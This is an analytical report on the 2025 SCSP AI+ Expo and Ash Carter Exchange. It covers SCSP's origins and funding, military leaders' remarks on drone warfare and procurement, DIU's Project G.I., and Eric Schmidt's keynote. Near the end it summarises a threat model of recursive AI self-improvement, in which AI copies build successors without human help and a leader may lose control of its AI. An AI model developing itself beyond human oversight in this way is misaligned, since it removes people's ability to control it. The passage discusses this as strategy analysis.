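# SCSP's 2025 AI+ Expo and the Ash Carter Exchange

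## The organiser, the Expo and the forum named for Ash Carter

The AI+ Expo and the Ash Carter Exchange were two events on artificial intelligence, technology and American power that took place together from June 2 to June 4, 2025, at the Walter E. Washington Convention Center in Washington, D.C. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit from Arlington, Virginia, ran both. Roughly 15,000 people came over the three days. The Expo, then in its second year, was a large exhibition and conference, free and open to the public. The Exchange was a much smaller forum for military commanders, defense officials and the people who build technology for them. It is named after Ash Carter, the physicist and former Secretary of Defense who died in 2022.

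### From a commission of Congress to a private project

SCSP grew out of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up in 2018 to advise it and the President on AI. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. His fellow commissioners included Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andy Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud business. Ylli Bajraktari, who had just been chief of staff to the national security adviser H.R. McMaster, directed the staff. The commission delivered a 756-page final report in March 2021 and closed that October. AI Today (2025), a magazine that Washingtonian Custom Media produced for the Expo, gives SCSP's own account of this history.

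The team wanted to continue its work after the commission ended. In the 1950s, Henry Kissinger had led the Special Studies Project, for which Nelson Rockefeller gathered experts from business, the military and universities to write reports on foreign policy, defense and domestic problems. Kissinger suggested that Schmidt revive the idea, this time to address AI and the threat from China. Schmidt launched SCSP on October 5, 2021, four days after the commission ended. SCSP's founding announcement, *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021), named Schmidt as its leader, Bajraktari as chief executive and four others as board members. Two of the board members, Robert Work and Michèle Flournoy, had held senior Pentagon posts under President Obama. Nadia Schadlow had been a deputy national security adviser under President Trump, and Mac Thornberry was a Republican who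 had chaired the House Armed Services Committee. According to AI Today, a call from Thornberry had brought Schmidt to the commission.

The continuity extends well beyond the top leaders. In 2026, SCSP's staff page, *Who We Are*, listed at least eleven people who had come from NSCAI, including its chief of staff, general counsel and director of operations.

SCSP's money came from a new source, the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, which is the family's private foundation. SCSP is part of the foundation, not an outside charity that applies for grants. The fund's tax filing for 2022, as reproduced by the data service Intellispect, lists the "Schmidt Special Competitive Studies Project" as one of the fund's own activities, alongside a talent award for teenagers. Granted AI, another data service, shows the same entry with expenses of $13.4 million. The filings in ProPublica's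 *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation* list Bajraktari among the fund's officers and key employees from 2021 on. The fund paid him $579,500 in 2022. By 2024 it paid him nothing, but it still paid SCSP's executive vice president and chief of staff. Eric Schmidt was the fund's unpaid president, and its assets that year were $1.59 billion.

SCSP fairly describes itself as "nonprofit" and "nonpartisan", but that description leaves out that it is one family's project and that the head of the family invests in the technologies on show. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington advocacy group, called SCSP a "privatized version of the AI Commission". SCSP is unlikely to dispute the facts behind that phrase, since its own history says Schmidt brought over the commission's team. The disagreement is over whether this matters. The Federal Advisory Committee Act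 required NSCAI, like other bodies advising the government, to open its meetings and records, and one of SCSP's current executives was responsible for the commission's compliance. A private foundation has no comparable duty beyond its annual tax return. EPIC also objected to SCSP's advice, citing an SCSP blog post that attributed protective AI regulation to "FOMO" and "virtue signaling".

As a think tank, SCSP has no official standing and must rely on persuasion. But few think tanks can put the Secretary of the Army and the Army's chief of staff on one stage, as SCSP did in June 2025.

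### What SCSP wants

SCSP's stated mission is for America to "win the techno-economic competition between now and 2030". ACTION, a research institute led from the University of California, Santa Barbara, quoted that mission statement after taking part in the 2025 Expo. Speaking about the competition, which is with China, Bajraktari told AI Today, "If we lose here, we will lose on everything."

The reasoning behind that sentence appears in the magazine, where Rama Elluru, who directs SCSP's work on governance, argued that the country with the best technology will also have the largest economy and the strongest military. Elluru also argued that this country will export its way of using AI along with the AI itself, which would mean surveillance if China leads and freedom and prosperity if the United States does. The evidence printed beside this argument is mixed. American private investment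 in AI reached $109.1 billion in 2024, about twelve times China's, while China's share of the world's top AI researchers had risen from a third in 2019 to about half. These figures support the claim that the contest is real, but they give much less support to the claim that a country which comes second loses everything, and nobody in the magazine argues for that second claim at any length.

Because of this urgency, SCSP's staff wanted faster permits for data centers and power lines, since a new transmission line in the United States can take ten years to build. They also wanted the government to organise its scattered scientific data so that developers could train models on it. PJ Maykish, the vice president for strategy, went furthest, proposing a national effort on the scale of the Apollo programme to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level abilities across most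 tasks. It would have its own "czar" and a cluster of projects near Washington, perhaps on a military base, where developers might avoid some of the regulation they face elsewhere. Maykish also asked for better security against theft and a plan to keep advanced systems away from adversaries. To prevent a race to build weapons that nobody can control, he wanted international agreements on ethical use, though Washington would probably struggle to get these from the rival it was trying to beat.

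An exhibition suits this programme. Ryan Carpenter, a special adviser at SCSP, spends much of the year visiting universities to tell students that the country needs them for this competition, and he ran the careers stage at the Expo. WTOP's *Robots roam the floor among racing drones at this AI expo* (2025), a local news report from the event's first days, said that SCSP brings everyone together because AI is a more centralized project in the countries it regards as adversaries. The American government does not direct its AI companies in that way, so SCSP instead gathers companies, agencies, soldiers and students in the same building.

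### Ash Carter

Carter trained as a theoretical physicist and spent about four decades in and around government, ending as the 25th Secretary of Defense from 2015 to 2017. He then directed Harvard's Belfer Center, which researches security and science. *The Xchange*, SCSP's page for the forum, honours him above all for repairing relations between the Pentagon and the technology industry. He was the first Secretary of Defense in more than twenty years to visit Silicon Valley, and he left behind three new institutions.

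The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) buys commercial technology for the military, usually from young companies that have never held a defense contract. Anshu Roy, the founder of the software company Rhombus Power, told AI Today that in the unit's early days he knocked on its door in Silicon Valley, and the man in charge opened it and gave him a chance to prove his product. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, urged the Pentagon to modernize its software and borrow working habits from commercial firms. The Defense Digital Service brought software specialists into the Defense Department.

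The tribute also reflects SCSP's own history. When speakers at the Exchange praise Carter's methods, they are praising offices where several of their hosts learned the work. Carter appointed Schmidt the first chairman of the Defense Innovation Board in 2016, and when Schmidt founded SCSP he said that invitation had started his public service. Michael Gable, SCSP's chief operating officer, had earlier run the board's operations. Angela Ponmakha, SCSP's chief of staff, had held the same title at DIU.

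Carter's widow, Stephanie Carter, was "jointly organizing" the 2024 forum with SCSP, according to SCSP's *The Ash Carter Exchange*, and the 2025 Expo's website named her as co-host. She is listed first on the 2023 forum's agenda, SCSP's *Agenda + Podcast Recordings*, and she moderated two sessions in 2026.

### Six gatherings and a shrinking name

| Date | Title | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| May 9, 2023 | The Ash Carter Exchange on Innovation and National Security | One-day forum, before the Expo existed |
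| May 7–8, 2024 | The same | Washington, with the first Expo |
| November 2024 | The Ash Carter Exchange | Cambridge, Massachusetts |
| June 2–4, 2025 | The full title in some notices, "The Exchange" in others | Washington, with the second Expo |
| September 25, 2025 | The Exchange: AI+ Autonomy for National Security | Austin, Texas |
| May 7–8, 2026 | The Exchange, also spelled "The Xchange" | Washington, with the third Expo (May 7–9) |

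Officials of Carter's generation spoke at the first forum, including Condoleezza Rice, former Secretaries of Defense Robert Gates and Leon Panetta, and a former head of Britain's foreign intelligence service. The serving Secretary of the Air Force and the service's chief of staff also attended, as O'Brien reported in *DAF senior leaders offer dialogue on defense innovation amid strategic competition*. A year later, SCSP's *The Ash Carter Exchange on Innovation and National Security* announced the "second annual" edition.

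Instead of waiting a year, SCSP held the third forum six months after the second, in Cambridge, which Carter had singled out as a technology hub for its universities and its biotech and robotics companies. Over 400 people attended, according to SCSP's *The Ash Carter Exchange*, and nearly 30 spoke. Because of that extra meeting, SCSP billed the June 2025 forum as "fourth in a series", although it was only the third spring or summer edition and came with only the second Expo. The fifth forum, on autonomous systems, took place in Austin that autumn. UT Austin's *Prof. Ufuk Topcu Speaks at The Exchange* (2025) confirms its date and host, and SCSP counted five past Exchanges when it advertised the one in May 2026.

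The forum's name varied in 2025. Events DC's *SCSP AI+ Expo*, the listing from the convention center's operator, gives the full title, including Carter's name. DARPA's *AI+ Expo*, a notice from the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has nearly identical text but calls the forum just "The Exchange". SCSP's own websites were also inconsistent. Someone searching for the June 2025 sessions may therefore find two titles and mistake them for two events. By September the short form had replaced the full title, though Carter's portrait and record stayed on the forum's page. SCSP gave no reason for the change in its notices. One practical advantage of the short title is that it leaves room for a theme after a colon, as in Austin.

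### How large the events were

The most complete figures for 2025 come from a press release, NewsUSA's *AI Expo 2025 Showcases Emerging Technology* (2025), which quotes Bajraktari and reads like SCSP's own account. It lists more than 15,000 attendees, more than 160 exhibitors and eight stages. ACTION also reported more than 15,000 attendees, along with 275 speakers. *SCSP AI+ Expo*, from the market research firm IDC, gives attendance as approximately 15,000. All three attendance figures may well come from the same count by the organiser.

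*PNNL Demonstrates AI Innovations at National Competitiveness Expo* (Mitchell-Jones, 2025), written for a national laboratory that exhibited there, puts attendance at more than 25,000, far above the other sources. That is probably too high. When SCSP began selling booths for its 2027 edition, its *Exhibit in 2027* advertised 18,000 registered attendees, and SCSP would surely have mentioned an audience of 25,000 if it had drawn one. Mitchell-Jones's figure may count people once for each day they attended, but this is a guess.

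The 2025 Expo can be compared only roughly with those of other years. SCSP's *2025 AI+Expo*, a recap of both years, lists over 150 exhibitors and nearly 30 sponsors for 2024, so the floor grew only a little in 2025, while the number of sponsors rose to more than 40. Attendance estimates for 2026 also disagree. In *Celebrating 250 Years of American Innovation*, SCSP told prospective visitors they would join "20,000 individuals", and ADST, an association for the study of diplomacy that had a booth, afterwards reported more than 20,000. The later sales page lists 18,000 registrations, 600 speakers and 200 exhibitors. Registrations normally exceed attendance, so 2026 was probably bigger than 2025, but perhaps not by much.

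Fees from the firms and agencies that exhibit help keep the event free to visitors. That sales page listed 2027 booths at $2,200 for a start-up and $50,500 for the largest, before a price increase in November 2026. SCSP also sold sponsorships, and it has support from the Schmidt fund.

### One stage and eight

The Exchange has averaged a little over 400 attendees and, on SCSP's totals, about 34 speakers each time. Everyone follows a single programme. SCSP features eight sessions from June 2025 on the forum's page, and five of their titles begin with "Delivering", including "Delivering the Army of the Future", "Delivering Maritime Dominance" and "Delivering Defense Innovation". Most talks on the 2026 agenda ran for between 15 and 40 minutes. SCSP's own staff moderated five of them, and newspaper journalists moderated two. This format suits officials who want to set out a plan or announce something,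 but it leaves little time for anyone to press them on it.

The Expo had more going on than any one visitor could see. Besides its eight stages, it had a bookstore with talks and signings, a marketplace where job-seekers met employers, and a hackathon, or programming contest, for more than 300 people. Military teams raced drones in the same netted arena as high school and college students, in what NewsUSA described as the first U.S. military drone competition held in Washington. WTOP reported that state governments were also on the floor, hoping to persuade technology firms to move.

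The two events were only loosely separated. SCSP published one agenda for both, and senior officials spoke at each. The Secretary of the Navy spoke at the Exchange, and the Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright, talked with Bajraktari on the Expo's main stage.

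## Military leaders at the Exchange

On June 1, 2025, the day before the two events opened, Ukraine's security service flew small explosive drones into air bases deep inside Russia and destroyed some of the bombers parked there. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that on the first day of the Exchange, senior American officers were asking whether their defenses could stop an attack like this raid, called Operation Spider's Web, and whether their forces could carry one out. But much of what they said on stage was about how slowly the Pentagon buys things.

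### The raid and its price

Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), a reconstruction from video and satellite images, describes 18 months of preparation. The Ukrainians smuggled drones and explosives into Russia and assembled wooden containers there, with roofs that opened by remote control. Trucks carried the containers toward five air bases, but the munitions meant for one base exploded on the way, and that attack never happened. Near the other four, pilots who may have been in Ukraine steered the drones over mobile phone networks, watching through each drone's camera. Some drones lost their signal, and Ukraine's security service said these switched to artificial intelligence and followed a planned route to the target.

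Gen. Randy George, the Army's chief of staff, told the Exchange, "Look at how cheap those systems were compared to what they took out." *Driscoll says Army must talk with manufacturers of drones* (Schere, 2025) reports that 117 drones, at roughly $800 each, caused $7 billion of damage. The drones cost about $93,600 in total, so each dollar spent on them destroyed about $75,000 worth of aircraft.

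Both the total cost of the drones and the damage they did are uncertain. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on the morning of June 5, Secretary of the Army Dan Driscoll first put the cost at "tens of thousands of dollars" and later at less than $20,000, which would make each drone cost about $170. He also raised the damage estimate to around $10 billion, according to the transcript, *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of the Department of the Army* (2025).

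The $7 billion figure comes from Ukraine, which said it had damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft, according to Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025). Outside counts are lower. Janes counted 12 aircraft destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged. Two American officials, in AviationNews.eu's *U.S. Estimates Ukraine Destroyed 10 Russian Warplanes in Weekend Drone Strikes*, estimated that up to 20 were damaged, including about 10 destroyed. The highest outside count in The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* is 23, which relies on drone footage that can show hits that leave no damage visible in satellite images.

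If the damage is reduced in proportion, from 41 aircraft to the 12 that Janes counted as destroyed, it comes to about $2 billion. Each dollar spent on drones would still have destroyed about $22,000 worth of aircraft. Even this estimate is shaky, because Russia no longer builds these bombers and cannot replace them at any price.

A bigger problem is that the sum includes only the drones. It leaves out the trucks, the containers, the explosives, the attack that failed and a year and a half of work by Ukraine's agents. CEPA, a think tank on European security, gave the ingenuity and planning as much credit as the cheap technology. If the whole operation cost $10 million (a hypothetical figure), $2 billion of damage is a return of about 200 to 1. That is still superb, but an army cannot expect to get it just by buying $800 drones, because the drones had to take off close to the runways and the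 hard part was getting them there unnoticed.

On whether American bases could have stopped the raid, Gen. David Allvin, the Air Force chief of staff, told the audience that the war in Ukraine had gone beyond anything "we even imagined" and that this "should humble us". At the Senate hearing, Driscoll said more bluntly, "We are not ready for it," and agreed that the Army was not doing enough to protect its bases. It was testing defenses ranging from ordinary heavy machine-gun rounds, through lasers and similar weapons, to interceptor missiles in Alaska. George worried about the cost of firing million-dollar missiles at cheap drones.

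After American and Israeli forces began attacking Iran in late February 2026, Iranian strikes hit at least 20 US bases and destroyed or damaged dozens of aircraft, according to BBC Verify satellite analysis reported in IBTimes UK's *How Did Iran Hit 20 US Bases and Destroy Dozens of Jets?* (2026). The strikes suggest that parked American aircraft were still badly exposed. They do not settle whether the United States could stop an attack like Spider's Web, because open retaliation in wartime is a different problem from trucks parked near the fence.

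### The Army's case for buying differently

George was complaining about two parts of Pentagon budgeting. The Program Objective Memorandum, or POM, is each service's spending plan for the next five years. A "program of record" is a weapon or system with an approved place in such plans, normally with its own requirements and funding. This arrangement works for a ship, which the Navy will keep for decades, but it works badly for drones because the enemy may have learned to jam an approved model by the time it reaches soldiers.

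DefenseScoop's *U.S. Army is already taking lessons from Ukraine’s drone attack* (2025) reported that George called all this "old thinking". The U.S. Department of Defense's *Service Leaders Talk Emerging Technologies at AI Expo* (2025) quoted him as saying that "everybody wants us to buy the same drone for the next 25 years." He wanted Congress to approve money for a whole class of equipment, such as drones, defenses against drones, or electronic warfare (jamming, and resisting enemy jamming). The Army would choose the specific product later, and change it when something better appeared.

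He was already testing this through a program called "transforming in contact", in which the Army gives units new commercial equipment and lets them work out how to use it during exercises and deployments. One unit had just taken close to 400 drones through the Army's training center in Louisiana. The previous record was a little over 200, set by a brigade in Europe that January. George told the senators that one of these brigades had become "300 percent more effective in lethal targeting in training", but he did not explain how the Army had measured that.

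The money was to come from the Army Transformation Initiative, a plan the Army had announced about a month earlier to merge headquarters and stop buying equipment it no longer wanted. Driscoll, on stage beside George, said the Army wanted to be the Pentagon's "innovation engine" and would earn that role by making its own cuts first. He said the cuts would free $3 billion, all of which would go to new purchases. At the Senate hearing he spoke of $48 billion in savings, presumably over a longer period. The cuts included the Humvee, the newer armored truck meant to succeed it, and 1,000 posts on the Army's own staff in Washington. Liang (2025) reported in *The INSIDER daily digest* that another Army general said that week that the service was "not asking for more money" for these changes.

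The senators largely accepted the diagnosis. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman, recalled that between 2002 and 2012 the Army had spent $50 billion on programs it later canceled. But he also called the country's defense manufacturers "brittle" and asked for stability, which a program of record gives them. Tammy Duckworth, a Democrat, pointed out that the light truck the Army preferred to the Humvee was a converted Chevrolet pickup that could not replace it as an ambulance.

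Elissa Slotkin, also a Democrat, was happy to give the Army flexible money. But Congress had already granted the Pentagon many powers to buy faster, and she thought the obstacle was its culture. Driscoll came close to conceding this a year later. At a May hearing recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of the Department of the Army* (2026), he said soldiers were ready to innovate but "our own bureaucracy and regulations are still holding them back."

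By then the Army had made some of the changes. Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, said it was moving toward buying by portfolio, much as George had asked. Driscoll thanked Congress for the past year's progress and requested "significantly more budget flexibility". Wicker said the Army had produced promising equipment, but "not at the speed and scale required by the threat". Ukraine was still the standard of comparison. Driscoll said that its command system connected every drone, sensor and weapon in a single network, and that the American one did not. He had just gathered engineers from dozens of companies at a base in Colorado to make the Army's equipment share data.

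There was also money for drones from outside the Army's own cuts. Wicker had said in June 2025 that a budget bill then before Congress contained $1 billion for small drones and another $1 billion for one-way attack drones, much of it for the Army. That is a large sum compared with Driscoll's $3 billion, so the Army's claim to be paying for its own reform seems slightly overstated.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed George in April 2026, before the reform was complete and, according to Reed, without explanation. Gen. Christopher LaNeve appeared beside Driscoll in May as acting chief of staff. Hegseth also fired Gen. David Hodne, the first commander of the new command responsible for the Army's transformation and training, according to the Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *In SASC Airland Hearing, Kelly Questions Army Officials on Munitions Shortfalls*. Driscoll, who had promised the changes,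 remained in office without two of the officers responsible for carrying them out.

### Expensive aircraft and cheap ones

Allvin faced a harder version of the Army's problem, because the Air Force's main weapons are among the most expensive in the world. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Allvin*, he argued that the service needs these "exquisite" aircraft, as officers call them, to get through strong air defenses, but that "not every part of our Air Force" has to be like that. For other jobs it could use attritable aircraft, which are cheap enough that a commander can accept losing them. A mixed fleet would avoid "breaking the bank on day one of the fight".

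Allvin's position was much more modest than Schmidt's keynote proposal for a drone-based military. He still wanted the F-47, the planned new fighter with a pilot on board. He linked crewed and uncrewed aircraft through human-machine teaming, in which the two fly together and AI helps people decide faster. The Air Force was also trying out AI for combining data from many sensors, for predicting when parts will fail and for strategic decisions.

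Cheap aircraft do not protect expensive ones on the ground, however, and Ukraine had just exploited that weakness. At the Senate hearing, Eric Schmitt, a Republican from Missouri, which has a major air base, called the Air Force "clumsy" at defending its assets against drones. He said private companies had offered it better methods, but it had carried on as before.

The Navy's speakers described similar cost problems. Vice Adm. James Pitts, who decides what capabilities the Navy needs, hoped to use high-powered lasers and microwaves against cheap one-way drones. He described a future "hybrid fleet" of crewed and uncrewed vessels and, like George, wanted more flexible funding. He also discussed cost overruns and repair backlogs in shipbuilding. The next day, Navy Secretary John Phelan said the Navy was considering whether the country needs new shipyards, and that he wanted to speed up the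 environmental reviews they would require.

Gen. Christopher Mahoney, second in command of the Marine Corps, talked as much about people as about machines, particularly about keeping experienced Marines longer. He also wanted units to spread out and give off fewer detectable signals. George had similarly said that "you can't really hide anymore on the modern battlefield". News of the Ukrainian raid had become public within minutes.

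Gen. Chance Saltzman, the head of the Space Force, spoke on June 3, mostly about Golden Dome, the planned missile shield for the United States. The Space Force would supply sensors to spot threats and would move the data quickly to whoever had to act on it. He admitted that much of the research remained to be done. He was also sending some personnel to work in industry for six months to a year to keep their skills current, and he planned a "futures command" to study the threats of the next 12 to 15 years. Rob McHenry of DARPA gave one of the forum's tech talks, on delivering advanced defense research.

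### Project G.I.

Doug Beck, the director of DIU, which Carter created to buy commercial technology, argued that civilian demand now drives fields like AI and biotechnology faster than the military can, so the Pentagon has to get better at using what companies already make (GovCIO Media, *DOD’s Tech Advantage Hinges on Commercial Collaboration, Says DIU Director*). His example was the most concrete announcement of the first day, Project G.I., a $20 million challenge for makers of drones and other uncrewed systems, which DIU opened the same day (DIU, 2025).

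DIU wanted equipment that small units could use when the enemy was jamming their communications or when they were far from supplies. A University of Florida notice lists three missions: operating under jamming, finding and hitting targets quickly, and scouting and striking in extreme cold. It also lists awards of up to $50,000 in the first phase and $500,000 in the second. DIU was looking for designs, although $20 million would buy 25,000 drones at $800 each.

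Defense News' *Pentagon prize challenge seeks ready-now uncrewed systems* (2025) explains the procedure. Companies could enter at any time until the end of the year. DIU would select some to demonstrate their systems live with military operators, then use the operators' opinions to choose which companies advanced. Winners might get a cash prize to improve their product, a contract for further prototyping, or an order for units to test and train with. In ordinary procurement, soldiers might not handle a system until the Pentagon has settled most of its features.

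Beck said an unusual fund made this possible. Congress normally funds research, procurement and day-to-day operations through separate accounts, and the military may not spend money from one account on the purposes of another. A small company can therefore build a working prototype and then wait years for procurement money. DIU had $220 million without these restrictions, so it could pay for both the prototype and the first purchases and go "all the way from idea to initial fielding with an operational unit".

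DIU can equip a first unit, but one of the services still has to buy in bulk. In written testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, Beck reported that DIU awarded 81 new prototype contracts in the 2024 fiscal year, worth $403.8 million, and moved 13 products into regular use. Over DIU's whole history, 56 percent of its projects had done so. This is a respectable rate for experimental technology, though it doesn't show how many units each service went on to buy.

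Project G.I. produced its first results on September 18, 2025, fifteen weeks after its launch. *DIU names five winners from inaugural Project G.I. prize challenge* (Maher, 2025) reports that Marine Corps evaluators picked small attack drones from Auterion, ModalAI, Neros and Nokturnal, and a component from Kraken Kinetics. This was fast for the Pentagon. Slotkin had told Driscoll that the military needs three years to go from concept to fielding "if we're lucky", and he replied that ten years was closer.

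But the five companies had won entry to more testing. They first had to pass a cybersecurity review and show that their supply chains complied with the legal ban on Chinese parts. ExecutiveGov reported that DIU might then add the drones to its catalogue of models that any part of the military may buy, while a Marine reconnaissance battalion tested them under jamming in three 60-day rounds. Even without delays, those trials would have lasted until March 2026. Project G.I. thus showed that DIU could select drones quickly, but it remained unclear whether anyone would buy them as fast. When SCSP held its next Washington forum in May 2026, DIU's military deputy director, Maj. Gen. Joseph Kunkel, had a 15-minute session titled "Drone Dominance".

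### Paparo on Taiwan

Most of these speakers took their examples from Ukraine, but they were preparing to deter a war with China. In a special address on June 2, Adm. Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, said China was on "a dangerous course" and that its manoeuvres around Taiwan "are not just exercises. They are rehearsals." The Star's *US Indo-Pacific commander calls PLA moves in strait ‘rehearsals’, not exercises* noted that he did not say outright what China was rehearsing, but the obvious meaning is an attack on the island or a blockade.

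Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States does not recognise Taiwan as an independent state, but it opposes any use of force and is committed to arming the island. American officials have often named 2027 as a year when China might act. Paparo added that China was exchanging technology and coordinating military activity with other autocracies. Like George and Beck, he called for moving at "the speed of combat, not committee", with help from scientists and industry.

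Liu Pengyu, the spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, responded the same day, saying that the biggest causes of instability in the strait were provocations by Taiwanese separatists and interference by foreign forces. He said China's drills were meant to deter the separatists, and he urged the United States to "stop fanning the flames".

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A drill can deter Taiwan only if it shows that China could attack, so outsiders may be unable to tell a deterrent from a rehearsal. Liu did not deny that the drills practise the use of force. The two sides disagree about whether China would attack unprovoked. American officials cite more frequent flights across the middle of the strait as evidence, but the flights don't show whether it would. Paparo had been saying similar things for months, and he spoke one day after a security conference in Singapore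 where Hegseth had called China a threat, which drew a formal protest from Beijing. SCSP clearly sympathizes with Taiwan, and in 2026 it invited Hsu Szu-Chien, Taiwan's vice minister of defense for policy, to give the special address.

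## Eric Schmidt's keynote on drones and the AI race

Schmidt wanted to go much further than the generals. In a session called "Delivering AI Advantage", he described the armed forces he would build if he could start from nothing, and a race for advanced AI that might lead one country to bomb another's data centers. Goldman (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt’s AI Expo serves up visions of war*, calls the session his keynote, but it was a fireside chat with Thom Shanker, a former Pentagon correspondent for The New York Times. It apparently took place on Tuesday, June 3, since Poulson's *Code Pink disrupts former Google CEO's interview at his DC AI expo* mentions protests on the Monday before it. Shanker interviewed Schmidt again in 2026, and Sozai's *Dr. Eric Schmidt* is a transcript of that interview.

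### Two layers of drones

Schmidt's imaginary military would have no Pentagon, no bureaucracy and no old equipment. Surveillance drones with powerful cameras would watch everything below from high altitude. An AI network, "presumably designed to be un-jammable", would connect them. When they spotted a target, they would immediately send a bomber drone. With such a system, he said, "it would be essentially impossible to invade a country by land". He also wanted swarms of defensive drones to protect American assets. According to the Tallassee Tribune's *Expert Explains AI’s Defensive Advantage*, a promotional article about the session, he said the United States had no good defense against drones.

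A month earlier, in the Milken Institute's *The Future of Warfare*, Schmidt had described almost the same design in Ukraine's "drone line", where surveillance drones stay in the air for 12 hours and direct bombers to their targets. He expected Ukraine to automate the process that year. Ukraine is therefore a fair test of his claim, and much of the evidence for and against it comes from Schmidt himself.

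Schmidt said that a $5,000 drone could destroy a $5 million tank, and that armies had almost stopped using armored vehicles at the front, except for about ten minutes at a time in the half-light, when neither ordinary nor thermal cameras work well. In 2026 he told Gardels, in *AI & Drones*, that Ukrainian drone units had caused 96 percent of Russian casualties that March. A column of tanks driving toward a capital, as Russia's did in 2022, would probably not get far against such a force.

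But Russia adapted by switching to small teams of riflemen, who are much harder to detect. When Schmidt spoke in May 2025, it was starting a new offensive around the city of Pokrovsk. Russian aircraft were also dropping glide bombs weighing 1,000 to 3,000 kilograms, for which he said there was "no defense". He estimated that Russia adopted Ukrainian inventions within six weeks, so an invader would soon have two layers of drones too. It would use them to hunt the defender's drone operators, who by 2026 were the most valuable targets on the battlefield.

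The un-jammable network is the weakest part of the design. Schmidt told the Milken audience that drones need radio links even when AI can find their targets, because targets move during a long flight and people want to see what they are hitting. He admitted he had once thought the AI would be enough. Russia is very good at jamming these links. Some companies had found ways through the jamming, but a year later Schmidt told Gardels that the link to the operator "will be cut", and that the drone must then finish the attack alone or become useless.

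Drones seem able to make a land invasion slow and very expensive. That is a major change in warfare, but it falls well short of making invasion "essentially impossible". Schmidt's confidence had fallen by September 2026. According to *Πρώην CEO της Google* (Golovan, 2026), he wrote in The Washington Post that he had left Ukraine more worried than at any time since the first days of the invasion.

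### Schmidt's drone company

At the keynote, Schmidt asked for "a small amount of the government's money" to go to American companies that wanted to build such systems. Many of those companies were exhibiting at the Expo. Schmidt had a drone company himself. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Pentagon Awards $500M to Perennial Autonomy for Counter-Drone Interceptors Proven in Ukraine* traces it from White Stork, which he launched quietly in 2023, to Project Eagle in 2024 and Perennial Autonomy in 2026. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) gives another earlier name, Swift Beat. Schmidt set out to build attack drones, but Ukrainian officials told him they more urgently needed something to stop the Shaheds, the cheap one-way drones that Russia was sending in waves.

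Schmidt's business was public knowledge by June 2025, as Forbes had reported on White Stork in January 2024. But neither Goldman nor the Tallassee Tribune reports that Schmidt mentioned it on stage, and neither includes a reply from him or SCSP about a conflict of interest. While discussing drone boats at the Milken Institute, he had said, "I don't run a company in this space". That may well be true of drone boats, but a listener who didn't know about his aerial drones could easily have misunderstood.

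In January 2026 the Pentagon gave Perennial a $5.2 million contract for an interceptor called Bumblebee (C4ISRNet, 2026). In May it awarded the company a contract worth up to $500 million over three years, according to *Joint Interagency Task Force 401 awards $500 million counter-UAS contract* (Scher, 2026). That amount is a ceiling on orders, so the company could receive much less. Perennial then came first for long-range attack in Drone Dominance, a $1 billion Pentagon program that tests drones and gives larger orders to the makers of those that score best. It won an order for 8,000 drones, according to *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (Terrill, 2026). The lower layer of bombers described in the keynote would need drones much like these.

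The Pentagon has good reasons to buy from Perennial. Its Merops interceptor costs about $15,000, far less than the million-dollar missiles that worried Gen. George, and destroys Shahed drones that cost between $30,000 and $50,000. The company also won its 8,000-drone order in a competition, although The Information's *Drone Startups Backed By Eric Schmidt and the Trump Family Win* notes that most of the entrants had failed to meet a ban on Chinese parts. These facts don't suggest that Schmidt's remark on stage won him any contracts.

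By one ethics scholar's standard, Schmidt should have told his audience about his stake in the company. After an earlier SCSP report on China raised the same concern, John Pelissero, who studies government ethics, told EE Times in remarks reproduced by the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics that anyone who advises officials should disclose financial interests "present or future" that are related to the advice.

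Schmidt had drawn similar complaints in his government posts. While he chaired the Defense Innovation Board, his suggestions of technologies and vendors troubled at least one ethics official, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*. When he joined the national AI commission, he filed a 38-page disclosure of his financial interests, far longer than those of his fellow commissioners, and EPIC says the government withheld all of it from the public. Senator Elizabeth Warren later wrote to remind the Secretary of Defense that he was responsible for having such advisers' interests reviewed (Office of Senator Warren, 2022). The disclosure and review rules applied to Schmidt as a federal adviser but not as chair of SCSP.

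### Six months behind

The second half of Schmidt's argument, which he had also made in a TED talk shortly before, was about AI itself. Schmidt expects AI progress to accelerate so steeply past some level of capability that a rival about six months behind the United States, which would be nearly a tie in most technologies, could never catch up. A rival that saw this coming, he argued, would have to consider bombing US data centers while it still could.

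The acceleration would come from AI that does AI research. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Schmidt wrote with Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, calls this "intelligence recursion". It describes a hypothetical AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Its owner makes 10,000 copies, which together design the next generation without human help. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would take a year.

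At that speed, a six-month lead equals five years of progress at the old pace. But the rival accelerates too when it reaches the same threshold. If both then move at the same tenfold speed, the rival stays six months behind on the calendar and five years behind in capability, but the gap stops growing. The lead becomes permanent only if the acceleration keeps increasing or the leader uses its advantage to hold the rival back. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest how it might do so, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure or a way to find its hidden nuclear submarines. A rival could fear these possibilities without being sure of them. It would also have reason to fear that the leader might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone.

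### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

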